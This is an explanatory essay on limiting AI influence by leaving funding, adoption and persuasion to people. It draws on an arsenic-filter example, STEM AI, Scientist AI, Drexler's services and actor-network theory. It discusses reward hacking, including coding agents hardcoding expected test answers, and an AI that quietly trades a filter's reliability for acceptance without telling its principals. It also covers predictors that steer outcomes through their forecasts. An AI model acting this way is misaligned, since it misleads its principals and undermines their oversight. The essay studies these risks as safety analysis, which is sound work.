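# Leaving adoption, funding and persuasion to people as a limit on what AI systems steer

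## What it means to leave enrolment to people

Leaving enrolment to people is a proposed way of limiting what advanced AI systems do. The AI solves a precisely stated technical problem, such as the design of a drug, a battery or a water filter. People then raise the money, deal with officials, win over users and decide whether to build the thing. The appeal is that a system that only does the chemistry would seem to have much less influence over the future than one that also works to get the result funded and adopted. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one design of this kind, STEM AI, which is a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics.

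Enrolment means getting people and organisations to take up the roles a project needs, such as funder, user, regulator or ally. The term comes from sociology, where Michel Callon's *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986) used it for roles "defined and attributed to actors who accept them". A ministry that has issued a permit therefore counts as enrolled, while one that has only received a letter does not.

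Human principals are the people the AI works for, who decide what to do with its results. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principals" in a similar sense. They are the parties Claude takes instructions from and acts for, as distinct from third parties whose interests it should only consider. One copy of Claude can therefore be the principal of another, for instance when it hands out work to subagents. The adjective "human" excludes that case. The division of labour means that the AI does the technical work and human principals do the enrolment.

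The two jobs are divided at the handover, when the AI gives its result to people, who decide whether to use it. A real project may have several handovers because people send designs back for changes, and each returned design gives some evidence of what people will accept.

The arrangement is meant to limit outcome-steering, which is choosing actions because of their predicted effect on the state of the world, including on what people do. An AI that designs a useful filter affects the world once someone installs it, whatever the AI's reasons for the design. But the AI steers outcomes only if its forecast of those effects helps determine which filter it designs.

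### A filter for village wells

Suppose a water charity asks an AI to design a filter that removes arsenic from village wells. The specification is a laboratory test in which technicians pour in water with a known amount of arsenic and measure how much comes out. Real-world success is the share of wells that give clean water two years later, which requires a funder to pay for the filter, a ministry to approve it, and households to use it every day and look after it. The charity's staff, who are the human principals, must enrol the funder, the ministry and the households.

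A water filter that works in the laboratory can still do little good if people stop using it. Sanchez, Levy and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of well-water treatment units to 600 households in Bangladesh*, followed 622 adults who each received a free household filter, of a type that a government research council had provisionally approved after laboratory tests. Within a week, the median arsenic level in participants' urine, which reflects what they had been drinking, fell from 117 to 51 micrograms per litre. By week 24 it was back up to 126, although field staff had kept visiting, replaced about 50 faulty filters and encouraged people to carry on. Sanchez and colleagues read the urine results as "fading use, not failing technology". All 215 filters whose water a laboratory tested at week 24 met the World Health Organization's guideline of 10 micrograms per litre. A year after the trial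 ended, 95% of participants had stopped using their filter, most of them because it was inconvenient.

That verdict may be slightly too simple. Participants complained that the water ran more and more slowly, probably because iron in the groundwater had clogged the filters. The flow rate after months of exposure to iron is an engineering property that a stricter laboratory test could have measured. So some of what looks like failed enrolment may have been a gap in the specification. That gap is unlikely to explain all of the decline, though, because use was already falling while field staff were still repairing filters for free.

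*Effectiveness, user acceptability and sustainability of Arsiron Nilogon* (Baishya, Baroi and colleagues, 2025) reports a better outcome in Kuruabahi, a village in the Indian state of Assam. To remove arsenic, a household stirs three cheap chemicals into a drum of water, waits an hour and filters the water through sand and gravel. Arsenic was undetectable in all 320 treated samples. Every household used the filter in the first year, and 70.63% were still using it after two years.

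Many people contributed to those results. A refinery company paid for the filters, and a local councillor organised meetings and storage. Trained volunteers helped with installation and handed out chemicals. The researchers went door to door and held four workshops, and households bought baking soda and came back for refills. The figures call for some caution because the research group that developed the method also assessed it, and it counted users through household visits rather than urine tests. The two-year figure is therefore not directly comparable with the one from Bangladesh. The filters removed the arsenic in both places, but whether anyone kept drinking the clean water depended on what people did afterwards.

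Back to the charity. The AI has two candidate designs:

- Design A is more reliable at removing arsenic, but it is unfamiliar to buyers.
- Design B is less reliable, but it looks like the filters that buyers already know.

Both filters can pass the laboratory test, A more dependably than B, but neither is obviously the right one to send. An effective filter doesn't help families who don't use it, and a popular filter that sometimes lets arsenic through gives families a false sense of safety.

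### What the AI earns reward for

How developers trained the AI partly determines which design it submits. In reinforcement learning, the training process adjusts the model so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes the ordinary form, in which the AI learns to maximise the expected sum of present and future rewards, though later rewards may count for less. A step that earns no reward itself can therefore become more likely because it leads to reward later. In the filter project, a design decision in the first month might earn reward only when an official signs a form in the tenth.

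Reward hacking is earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. It happens because the score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of software tests. Passing them stands in for writing code that works, and coding agents sometimes write the expected answers into the program. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models do this more often, and no remedy that holds up reliably as capabilities grow. The equivalent for a filter would be a design that works well in the laboratory's artificial groundwater but clogs in a real well.

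Developers could reward the AI in the filter project in three ways.

| Reward | What decides it | When it comes | In the filter project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification reward | A technical test fixed in advance, whatever happens after the handover | As soon as someone runs the test | The filter's result in the laboratory |
| Outcome reward | What happens after the handover, such as use, sales or lives saved | Once results are in, perhaps years later | The share of wells that give clean water after two years |
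| Approval reward | An overseer's forecast of how useful a step will be | Before anyone sees a result | An engineer's judgement of the proposed design |

Specification reward fits the division of labour most naturally, because the AI is scored only on the work assigned to it. Its weakness, as Bangladesh shows, is that a test can leave out whatever makes people stop using the filter.

Outcome reward fixes that weakness by scoring the result the charity cares about. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the prominent reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn this way, from measurable signals in the world such as resting heart rate, CO₂ levels and test results. Several of these signals depend on people's choices. A health assistant's advice can lower someone's heart rate only if they follow it, so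 a reward tied to heart rate partly rewards the assistant for having its advice followed. Likewise, clean water from the wells after two years requires both a working filter and the ministry's agreement.

In Farquhar and colleagues' definition of approval reward, the overseer can put any amount of effort into the forecast, up to prediction markets or entire research projects, but should not use the observed result of the agent's own action. An engineer who scores the filter designs may mark B up on the guess that households will want it. The engineer makes that guess, and no later sales figure raises or lowers the AI's score.

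### Three ways of influencing people

People stand between the AI's design and the clean water, and the AI might do something about them by three quite different routes.

An AI system might contact people itself, by emailing the ministry, ringing the funder or posting advertisements where households will see them. This is how most people imagine an AI persuading someone. It is also the easiest kind of persuasion to notice, because messages have recipients and usually leave a record.

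The AI might word its report to win people over. It has to tell the charity something about its design, and the charity will pass much of that on. The report could contain only true sentences and still open with a picture of B next to a filter that every villager recognises, leaving the less flattering reliability figures for an appendix. A careful reader can still catch this by comparing the report with the test data, if the charity employs such a reader and gives them the data and enough time.

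The AI might instead submit design B because it predicts that the ministry and the households will accept B and reject A. It writes to nobody and its report is plain, so there is no persuasive message to inspect. B passes its test, and an engineer could give good technical reasons for it. Only a comparison with A, which the charity may never see, would reveal that predicted acceptance had influenced the choice.

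Designing for acceptance is not misconduct in itself. Human engineers do it all the time, and the people of Araihazar might have been better off if someone had done more of it. If the charity asks for a filter that villagers will use, an AI that submits B may be doing just what the charity asked. But if the charity asked for the most reliable filter and meant to do the persuading itself, the AI has traded reliability for acceptance on the charity's behalf without saying so.

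An AI's ability to influence people is different from its incentive to do so. It may know how to flatter a ministry but get no reward for it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "instrumental control incentive", which an agent has over a variable if it could get more reward by way of influencing that variable. In the filter project, the variable to watch is the decision of the ministry or of a household.

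Taking away the AI's email account and telephone stops it from contacting the ministry, whichever reward it trained on. It can still word a report and choose a design without them, and both tasks are part of the technical job that the division of labour gives to the AI. Which of the three routes does the division of labour rule out, and under which reward?

There are four main positions on leaving enrolment to people. Hubinger's STEM AI represents the hope that an AI confined to technical problems, and kept from modelling human beings, will be far less able to trick people, who can then handle adoption, funding and persuasion themselves. If Callon and the French sociologist Bruno Latour are right that winning allies is part of technical success, there may be no purely technical job to give the AI. The analysis by Everitt and colleagues supports a more conditional worry, that an AI whose reward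 depends on what people decide has a stake in their decisions even when persuading them is officially someone else's job. The method of Farquhar and colleagues suggests addressing this by ending the AI's reward at the handover and using an overseer's forecast instead of observed results.

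## The view that AI can solve the technical problem and people can do the rest

People routinely buy designs and analysis from specialists whose opinions on everything else they ignore. A charity, for example, can use a filter designed by a chemist without letting the chemist run the charity. People could use an advanced AI in the same way, as an extremely good specialist.

Designers have tried to secure this arrangement in different ways. Hubinger's STEM AI keeps knowledge of people out of the system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would allow that knowledge but give the system no goals. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, would keep each task small.

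### STEM AI: knowing nothing about people

STEM AI's developers would train it only on technical problems and use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a model computes internally, to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. In the filter project, such a system might have information about how arsenic binds to iron and how water moves through sand, but it would have none about government ministries.

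Hubinger expects a model trained without data about people to be worse at tricking them, because it would know little about them. Emailing a ministry, slanting a report and choosing a design because it looks familiar all depend on predicting how people will react, so leaving people out of the training data would make the model worse at all three.

Hubinger judges the design on four criteria and does not rate it especially highly. One criterion is outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that actually pursued its training objective. Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably fails this one, because the best possible problem-solver would tend to acquire goals that help with almost any objective and bring it into conflict with people. For example, a system trying to prove theorems could always use more computers, which people own.

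Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. Confining the model to science helps, but a model that thinks only about science could still build another model that thinks about people. Hubinger suggests either preventing the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or making any such search myopic, so that it judges an output against a fixed standard and ignores the consequences. Both should be easier if the model never has to simulate people, since modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one. If either approach worked, STEM AI could be safe overall despite failing on outer alignment.

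The remaining criteria concern whether anyone would choose to build STEM AI. Training competitiveness is whether a leading developer could train this way without losing its lead. Hubinger left that open in 2020 because it depended on how quickly machine learning would get good at science compared with other fields. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system does what people want advanced AI for. A system limited to science would be useless for many jobs, though Hubinger notes that advances in fields like protein folding could be worth more than everything else AI might offer. However, STEM AI could not help make later AI systems safe, because that requires thinking about people. Hubinger worries that it would speed up the arrival of more powerful AI without making that AI safer.

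### Scientist AI: predicting without wanting anything

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. They argue that an AI poses the kind of danger they fear only if it combines intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its only action would be to state probabilities, and its training is meant to leave it without preferences about what happens.

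The system has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory's weight follows a standard rule:

weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the shorter it is. Ten extra bits of length cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes hidden agendas less likely, since a theory with a secret goal written into it would be longer and would probably predict worse.

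Suppose some of the charity's filters have slowed down. One theory, with a weight of 0.8, is that iron in the water is the cause, which implies a 90% chance that a filter in a new iron-rich well will clog. Another, with a weight of 0.2, is that the sand was badly packed, which implies a 30% chance. The system's overall estimate that the new filter will clog is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. The system can also propose the experiment that would best distinguish the theories, such as running identical filters on water with and without iron. People then carry out the experiment and add the results to the data.

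Unlike STEM AI, this system has to learn about people, because it learns largely from what they write. Its training treats most sentences as evidence that somebody wrote them, without assuming they are true. A brochure calling a filter safe is recorded as a manufacturer's claim, which the system must explain. The charity could therefore ask how many households will still be using design A in two years, a question STEM AI could not interpret.

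A system that can forecast what households will do has some of the knowledge it would need to influence them, so much depends on how it is trained. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case for LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025. Its central requirement, consequence-invariance, is that training must never favour a predictor because of what happens when people act on its predictions. This forbids outcome reward and appears to forbid approval reward too, because an overseer's forecast of usefulness is a forecast of consequences. That would make the requirement stricter than the method of Farquhar and colleagues.

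A toy example in the safety case shows how consequence invariance could block steering. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast of the next move shifts the odds. To hold the number near +5, a predictor would have to push it up from below and down from above. A fully consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image futures alike, so any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5, and it cannot hold the number near +5. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. A ministry's approval and its refusal, for example, may not be mirror images in the required sense.

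Real predictors will also make lopsided errors, especially partway through training. For these, the safety case proves a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training score, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take a long series of errors in the same direction. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share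 making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They give that figure only to illustrate the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

The bound is much less reassuring about filters, because a single answer that overstates design B's reliability could change the charity's choice, with no need for coordinated errors. The only protection comes from consequence-invariance, since the training gave the predictor no incentive to favour B.

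An honest predictor also influences people by answering them. If it forecasts that funders will abandon design A, funders who read the forecast may abandon it as a result. The 2025 proposal suggests asking the predictor what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. The safety case allows the forecast to account for its own effects. If several forecasts would each come true once given, it has separate code choose between them by written criteria that people can audit.

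Much the same applies to choosing a filter. An overview on LawZero's *Research* page describes a generator that comes up with ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them. In the filter project, the estimator could report two numbers for each design, one for arsenic removal and one for expected use, and the charity would decide how to weigh them. If the charity told the generator to look for whatever villagers would accept, the whole system would steer towards acceptance, but it would do so on a written instruction, which is an improvement on an AI that quietly submits B.

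Most of this has not been built yet. The safety case sets requirements for converting text into attributed claims but gives no finished algorithm, and it does not cover agents that developers might build on top of the predictor. LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD $300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a rather promotional article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use will be as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

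### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from how companies develop AI, which is by building systems that do particular tasks. Drexler argues that this could continue until AI services cover every task people want done, including developing new services. No single system would need its own goals about the world at large. A service would receive a job and a limited amount of time and computing, deliver a result and stop.

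Drexler thinks a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge. A translation system has to know a great deal about the world, including how people talk and what they mean, but its only task is to translate. This view is closer to Bengio's position than to STEM AI.

Drexler also draws a distinction that bears on enrolment. Developers who optimise advice for the results it produces also optimise it for being accepted, because advice that nobody takes produces nothing. They can avoid this by optimising for the results the advice would produce if the client took it. With this approach, the AI in the filter project would score each design on how much arsenic it would remove if every household used it daily. Design A would win, and B would get no credit for looking familiar.

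The Bangladesh trial shows a drawback of this approach. If the score assumes that households use the filter every day, a filter so slow that everyone gives up on it isn't penalized. The assumption removes the incentive to please people, but it also removes the incentive to make something they are willing to use.

Customers may also prefer one general system to several limited ones. Hubinger says the value of narrow systems depends heavily on whether truly general AI is feasible and economically necessary, and refers readers to Drexler for a fuller analysis.

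### The shared argument

Put together, the case for the division of labour runs roughly as follows:

1. People can check the AI's result without trusting the AI.
2. The technical work needs little knowledge of people.
3. Money, office and legal authority stay with humans.
4. So an AI can work at full strength on the technical problem while people decide what happens in the world.

The premises back each other up. If a bad design gets past the checks, an official can still refuse it, and an AI that knows little about officials will struggle to persuade them to accept it. Scientist AI and many of Drexler's services do not fit premise 2 as it stands. The premise would cover all three designs if it were changed to "the AI either knows little about people or has nothing to gain from what they decide."

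### Checking a proof and checking a filter

The best case for the first premise comes from mathematics. The 3-SAT problem has a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With n switches there are 2^n settings, so 100 switches give about 10^30. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no method could avoid exponential growth in the time needed, and computer scientists had relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard.

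In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the hypothesis, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

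A proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasively the proof is written or who wrote it. People still have to read the theorem's statement to make sure that the Lean version means what the hypothesis meant, but that is much less work than following the whole proof. It also matters little if the AI picks the proof that mathematicians will like best, because every valid proof establishes the same result. But if an AI picks the filter that villagers will like best, that filter may be less reliable than another it could have picked.

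No checker can certify that a filter will succeed in the villages, because success depends on what households do after the laboratory test. Finding out whether it succeeded also requires people to take part in a study. Sanchez and colleagues had to persuade hundreds of adults to accept a filter and provide urine samples before they could discover that people had stopped using their filters.

Judging an idea may not be easier than having one, though people often say it is. Hubinger, discussing a different proposal, points out that a bad idea can be convincing until someone tries it, and that an approach that rewards convincing ideas will look better than it is if the flaws take a long time to appear. Proofs avoid this problem because they can be checked quickly and completely. With a filter, the staff must decide whether to pay for thousands of units long before they know how many families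 will keep using them, so they have to trust a forecast, which may well be the AI's.

So the first premise holds for proofs, and for engineering to the extent that a test measures what people care about. Even a stricter test, run for months with iron-rich water, would only show that the filter works, while the charity wants people to drink clean water.

### Can a specification replace knowledge of people?

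An obvious objection to the second premise is that a lot of useful science, such as medicine, is about people. Product designers also have to know what people can lift, afford and put up with. An AI that knew nothing about human beings might be limited to pure mathematics and a few branches of physics.

Supporters of this view reply that people can write their needs into the specification. The charity can require that the filter still deliver 20 litres an hour after six months on iron-rich water, and that one person be able to clean it in five minutes without tools. It doesn't have to explain why families hate slow filters. Engineers also turn needs into specifications when they set a seat height for comfort. A drug company worried that patients will forget their pills can ask for a drug that works with one dose a week.

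This is a good reply, particularly for medicine. Treating a disease requires detailed knowledge of human bodies, but not of what a health minister believes and fears, which a model would need in order to manipulate the minister. The premise requires only that the model have little knowledge of minds, which is easier to arrange than little knowledge of people in general, though even this weaker condition would be hard to meet in research on pain or depression.

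Still, people have to know about a requirement before they can specify it. The filter in Bangladesh had passed its official tests, and its inconvenience became clear only once families had it in their kitchens. A specification usually improves through failure, and each new requirement gives the AI another clue about its customers. After ten rounds, even a system trained only on chemistry could have a fair idea of what this ministry rejects, if it remembers the earlier rounds. Scientist AI would treat each question as if it were the first, but the latest specification would still include the requirements added after earlier failures.

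That leak seems tolerable because a written requirement gives a model far less knowledge of human nature than it could pick up from the internet, and people can see exactly what they have disclosed. If the charity writes that the filter must resemble those already on sale, anyone who reads the specification can object.

The larger difficulty is that the strongest technical systems are not trained on technical problems alone. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how today's most powerful AI is usually trained to imitate vast amounts of human writing and then rewarded for answers that users approve. Claude, which produced one of the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is a general model of this kind. Its refutation shows that people can check an AI's work without trusting the AI, but it does not show that a system ignorant of people could have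 done the work.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that developers could use a powerful general system to train a narrow one with some of the same skill but knowledge of only the relevant science. This would give the charity a system that is good at chemistry but has no knowledge of ministries. Developers would need a general system they could trust to train the narrow one, and Scientist AI is meant to solve the problem of building such a system.

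### Who holds the authority

The third premise is true in the simplest sense. If officials must sign the permit and a funder must release the money, even the best filter design can go unused until they do. People can also say no for reasons the AI never considered.

But people can have the authority to decide without being able to decide independently. An official who receives only design B can approve or refuse it, but cannot choose A. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that even an AI on an isolated computer can act on the world through the people who operate it, and that an AI which only answers questions still acts through whoever uses the answers.

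People can also let an AI steer their decisions while they keep the formal authority. The same paper warns that someone could use Scientist AI to write persuasive messages for manipulating the public, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. A charity that followed such advice in its dealings with the ministry would still sign every letter, even though the AI was choosing its actions. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers for harm, but a polite and effective letter about water filters would presumably pass. It is a separate question whether people will keep doing the persuading themselves once AI can do it faster and more cheaply.

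Keeping people in charge limits what the AI decides, but it does not guarantee that they will use the results well. Hubinger fears that STEM AI's discoveries would speed up the development of more dangerous AI. That could happen even if a person approved every step.

The authority to decide would matter more if there were more options to choose from. *AI Safety* (2026) argues for surrounding Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, so that its predictions are only one part of the safeguards. The charity could do something similar on a small scale by asking for the raw data and every design that passes the test, then giving both to an engineer who had no part in the project. The engineer would have to know enough about filters to recognize B's trade-offs.

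## The view that winning allies is part of technical success

To limit an AI to technical work, people have to be able to say what that work is. In the 1980s the French sociologists Callon, in a study of scallop fishing, and Latour (1987), in *Science in Action*, argued that people usually can't say this in advance. In their account, engineers find out what problem they are solving while they recruit the people who will pay for the solution, use it and defend it. Sociologists call this approach actor-network theory, and *What has become of critique* also calls it "enrolment theory". If Callon and Latour are right, nobody can say where the job of a system like STEM AI ends.

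### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Callon followed three marine biologists who wanted to save the scallop fishery of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. Starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had nearly wiped out the scallops at Brest, and catches at St Brieuc were falling too. The biologists had seen people in Japan farm scallops by hanging collectors in the sea. Larvae attach to the collectors, grow there out of reach of predators, and then spend two or three years on the seabed before the harvest. The biologists hoped to do the same in Brittany, but nobody knew whether the local species attached to anything.

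Callon sorts what the biologists did next into four stages, which overlap in practice. In the first, problematisation, they described the situation so that everyone else needed them. By their account, fishermen who wanted an income in ten years' time and scientists who wanted to understand a neglected species both needed to know how the larvae anchor, and the scallops' survival depended on the answer too. Callon calls this question, which the biologists were studying, an obligatory passage point.

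Interessement means holding others to the roles the biologists had given them, and weakening their ties to anyone who might draw them elsewhere. For the larvae, the biologists hung lines of fine-netted bags in the bay, which kept starfish out and young scallops in. They met repeatedly with the fishermen's representatives, showed them graphs of the shrinking stock and promoted the Japanese results. At conferences they told other scientists how little anyone knew about scallops.

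Successful interessement leads to enrolment, which happened differently for each group. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion. The other scientists accepted that the larvae had anchored, provided the biologists credited earlier research. Enrolling the larvae took by far the most effort. Strong currents kept them from settling, tangled lines shook them loose, and collectors stuffed with straw or broom let too little water through, so the biologists had to work out the right place, depth and material.

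In the last stage, mobilisation, a few individuals come to represent many. About a hundred anchored larvae served as evidence about every scallop in the bay, a few delegates represented the fishermen, and the handful of scientists who attended the conference represented their profession. By November 1974 the biologists could speak for all three groups in a lecture theatre in Brest.

It didn't last, and in the following years the collectors came up empty. Scallops from the first successful batch were growing in a protected part of the bay, behind a concrete belt, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen went in and dredged them up. Other scientists, the biologists' director and their funders grew sceptical. The biologists changed the collectors and began a large campaign to educate the fishermen, and Callon's account ends there. Things may have turned out better, since a footnote reports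 that by 1984 the fishermen were earning about £25,000 a year for five hours' work a week, six months a year, which Callon attributes to the alliances.

Callon deliberately uses the same words for larvae and fishermen, but warns readers not to imagine that the larvae have motives. The difference matters a good deal for dividing labour between AI and people. An AI could advise on technical work such as moving a collector into calmer water, but the arrangement leaves it to people to get fishermen to leave a reserve alone at Christmas, when scallop prices are highest. The two efforts also failed separately. Better relations with the fishermen would not have filled the empty collectors, and the fishermen raided scallops that the method had successfully produced.

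The biologists did both jobs themselves, but nothing in the case suggests that they had to. They put most of their effort into the larvae and trusted what the fishermen's delegates told them. A fisheries officer who knew the crews might well have done better at winning over the fishermen.

### How engines and vaccines spread

Latour starts from the problem that an invention fails unless other people take it up, but those people tend to change it. An inventor therefore has to recruit allies and keep them from turning the invention into something else. Latour's solution is translation, which means interpreting other people's interests so that people pursue those interests by way of the inventor's work.

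The easiest way to win allies is to offer people something they already want. Another is to persuade them that supporting your work will help them reach their own goal. In the early twentieth century, navies were building battleships with so much steel that magnetic compasses became unreliable. Sperry's group had no working gyrocompass yet, but it persuaded the navy to pay for developing one so that its ships could navigate. A bolder method is to change what people think they want. In the early 1940s, American generals saw little point in the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal for an atomic bomb, because new weapons took a generation to develop. Szilard asked how they expected to win if Germany got the bomb first. The generals still wanted to win the war, but they now saw that it could be decided by an atomic bomb, so they needed physicists.

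Latour contrasts this translation model with what the book calls the diffusion model, in which a good idea spreads on its own. A genius has the idea and everyone else passes it on. The diffusion model brings in society only to explain why an idea spreads slowly, usually by pointing to stubborn or backward people. In the translation model, an idea spreads only as far as people have reasons to pass it on, and each of them may change it.

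The diesel engine is the clearest of Latour's examples. In 1897 Rudolf Diesel, the first investors and the manager at the engineering firm MAN all thought development was over. But the engines kept breaking down, and one buyer after another returned the prototypes and asked for a refund. Diesel went bankrupt. A few MAN engineers kept working on a single engine, which ran in a match factory by day and needed their overhaul every night. Around 1908 MAN finally had an engine it could sell as an ordinary piece of equipment. So many people had changed it by then that engineers at a 1912 meeting of naval architects argued about whether it was Diesel's engine at all.

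Louis Pasteur's allies changed the goal as well as the product. Hygienists who wanted to clean up nineteenth-century cities were repeatedly caught in the conflict between rich and poor, since any regulation looked either too radical or like another way to punish the poor. Microbes gave them a way around this conflict. A rich man's son could die because a maid carried typhoid, so the rich had their own reasons to pay for clean water. Health officers, vets and farmers were so keen that they expected the end of all infectious disease on the evidence of a few vaccinated hens. Many doctors thought the same experiments were premature, and prevention also threatened their income. They came round in about 1894. Latour's explanation is that Pasteur's institute had worked with them on a new diphtheria serum, which cured patients who were already ill, whereas on the diffusion model they had finally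 seen sense.

That is a human version of submitting design B, and it was hardly sinister, since people with diphtheria needed a cure. But the people who moved from prevention to cure knew they were making that change.

The spread of Pasteur's anthrax vaccine fits the diffusion model rather better. In May 1881, at a farm in Pouilly-le-Fort near Paris, Pasteur's team publicly vaccinated some sheep, then infected them along with an unvaccinated group. The vaccinated sheep lived and the others died. Cassier reports in *L'invention et la diffusion du vaccin charbonneux* that farmers in France and abroad were soon asking for more vaccine than the laboratory could make. An invention that visibly works may need very little translation for people who are losing sheep.

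However, Pasteur designed the trial for an audience. In *Scrutiny or public spectacle?*, an article for the vaccine alliance Gavi, Prabhu (2026) treats it as a lesson in earning trust in new health technologies. Pasteur also did not disclose how the team had prepared the vaccine, and historians could not read the laboratory notebooks until 1971. The trial therefore gave farmers sound evidence on the point they cared about, but it gave rival scientists a misleading picture of the method. The water charity could give households the same kind of sound evidence by testing its filter at a village well while they watch. People could run that test without an AI helping to persuade anyone.

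### The laboratory head and the colleague at the bench

The fourth chapter of *Science in Action* describes a case that looks a lot like the division of labour. One observer spends a week following the head of a Californian laboratory that studies a brain substance Latour calls pandorin. A second observer spends the same week with a colleague who works there.

The head of the laboratory is hardly ever there. Within a few days the head flies to Aberdeen to meet a scientist who doubts that pandorin is a distinct substance, discusses patents and clinical trials with a drug company in the south of France, and talks to the French health ministry about a new laboratory. In the Oval Office, the head and representatives of diabetic patients press the President for research money. Back home, the head visits a slaughterhouse to ask whether the staff could cut up sheep's heads without damaging the part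 of the brain that the laboratory needs.

The colleague spends twelve hours a day at the bench or in the office, running tests on pandorin. She takes few phone calls, all from the head, suppliers or scientists doing similar work elsewhere. She says she is "just doing science" and would rather keep her distance from lawyers, industry and government.

This division of labour works. She makes progress on the technical problem while the head wins allies, and neither has to do the other's job. An AI in her position would not need direct access to the President.

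But a year later the observers compare notes and find that her work depends on the head's. She has published in a section of a journal that the head created. A diabetes association pays for her technician, two students joined her after hearing the head lecture, and the sheep brains now arrive in much better condition. She also has a new Swiss instrument for mapping tiny amounts of such substances, partly because the head helped to set up the company. Latour concludes that scientists can work inside the laboratory because others are outside it winning support.

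Latour's counterexample is João, an electronics engineer in São Paulo who designs chips and whose technical work stalled even though it was free of outside interests. João and a supervisor had hoped that the Brazilian government would back a home-grown computer industry, but the government let in cheaper and better foreign chips. The supervisor left for Belgium. Five years into a doctorate, João had not written a page of the thesis, and nobody still in Brazil could tell João whether an idea was any good.

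Latour refuses to draw a fixed line between the content of science and its context. The passage supports a more modest claim. The head's efforts influence which questions the bench worker can study, with what equipment and how soon, but nobody at the slaughterhouse or the White House tells her what pandorin does. If anything, the head's promises make her job harder, because her data must hold up when sceptics test what the head has claimed.

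Putting an AI at her bench raises two complications. The first is that bench workers write papers, and Callon counts scientific argument as a device for winning people over. The head tells off a young researcher for not having drafted the pandorin paper. An AI that writes up its own results is therefore doing some persuading, however plain its style. The second is that the head understands the science, reads the latest figures and helps to choose equipment. Without that knowledge, the head could hardly have taken on the sceptic in Aberdeen. A charity would therefore be dividing the labour in the wrong place if it sent a fundraiser who knows nothing about filters to face the ministry's engineers.

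### The dispute over actor-network theory

Other scholars of science attacked this work, mostly for the way it treats things like scallops. Collins and Yearley (1992) called their paper *Epistemological chicken*, after the game of dare, because they thought sociologists were competing to abandon common sense the furthest. They objected that Callon knew what the larvae had done only because the biologists said so, and that an explanation giving the larvae a part in the outcome relies on the authority of scientists, which the sociologist set out to explain. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes Collins's own rule, which was to treat the natural world as though it had no effect on our perception of it.

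Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, took Collins and Yearley to be accusing them of smuggling naturalism and technical determinism back in. They replied that their critics had got themselves into a quandary and that actor-network theory was the only way out.

David Bloor's principle of symmetry holds that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. In *Anti-Latour* (1999), he objected that Latour fails to distinguish things from people's beliefs about them. Two physicists can study the same electrons and disagree, so the electrons alone can't explain the disagreement. In *For Bloor and Beyond* (1998), Latour acknowledged a debt to Bloor but said the French group could not keep Bloor's approach intact because of "its impossible definition of the social world".

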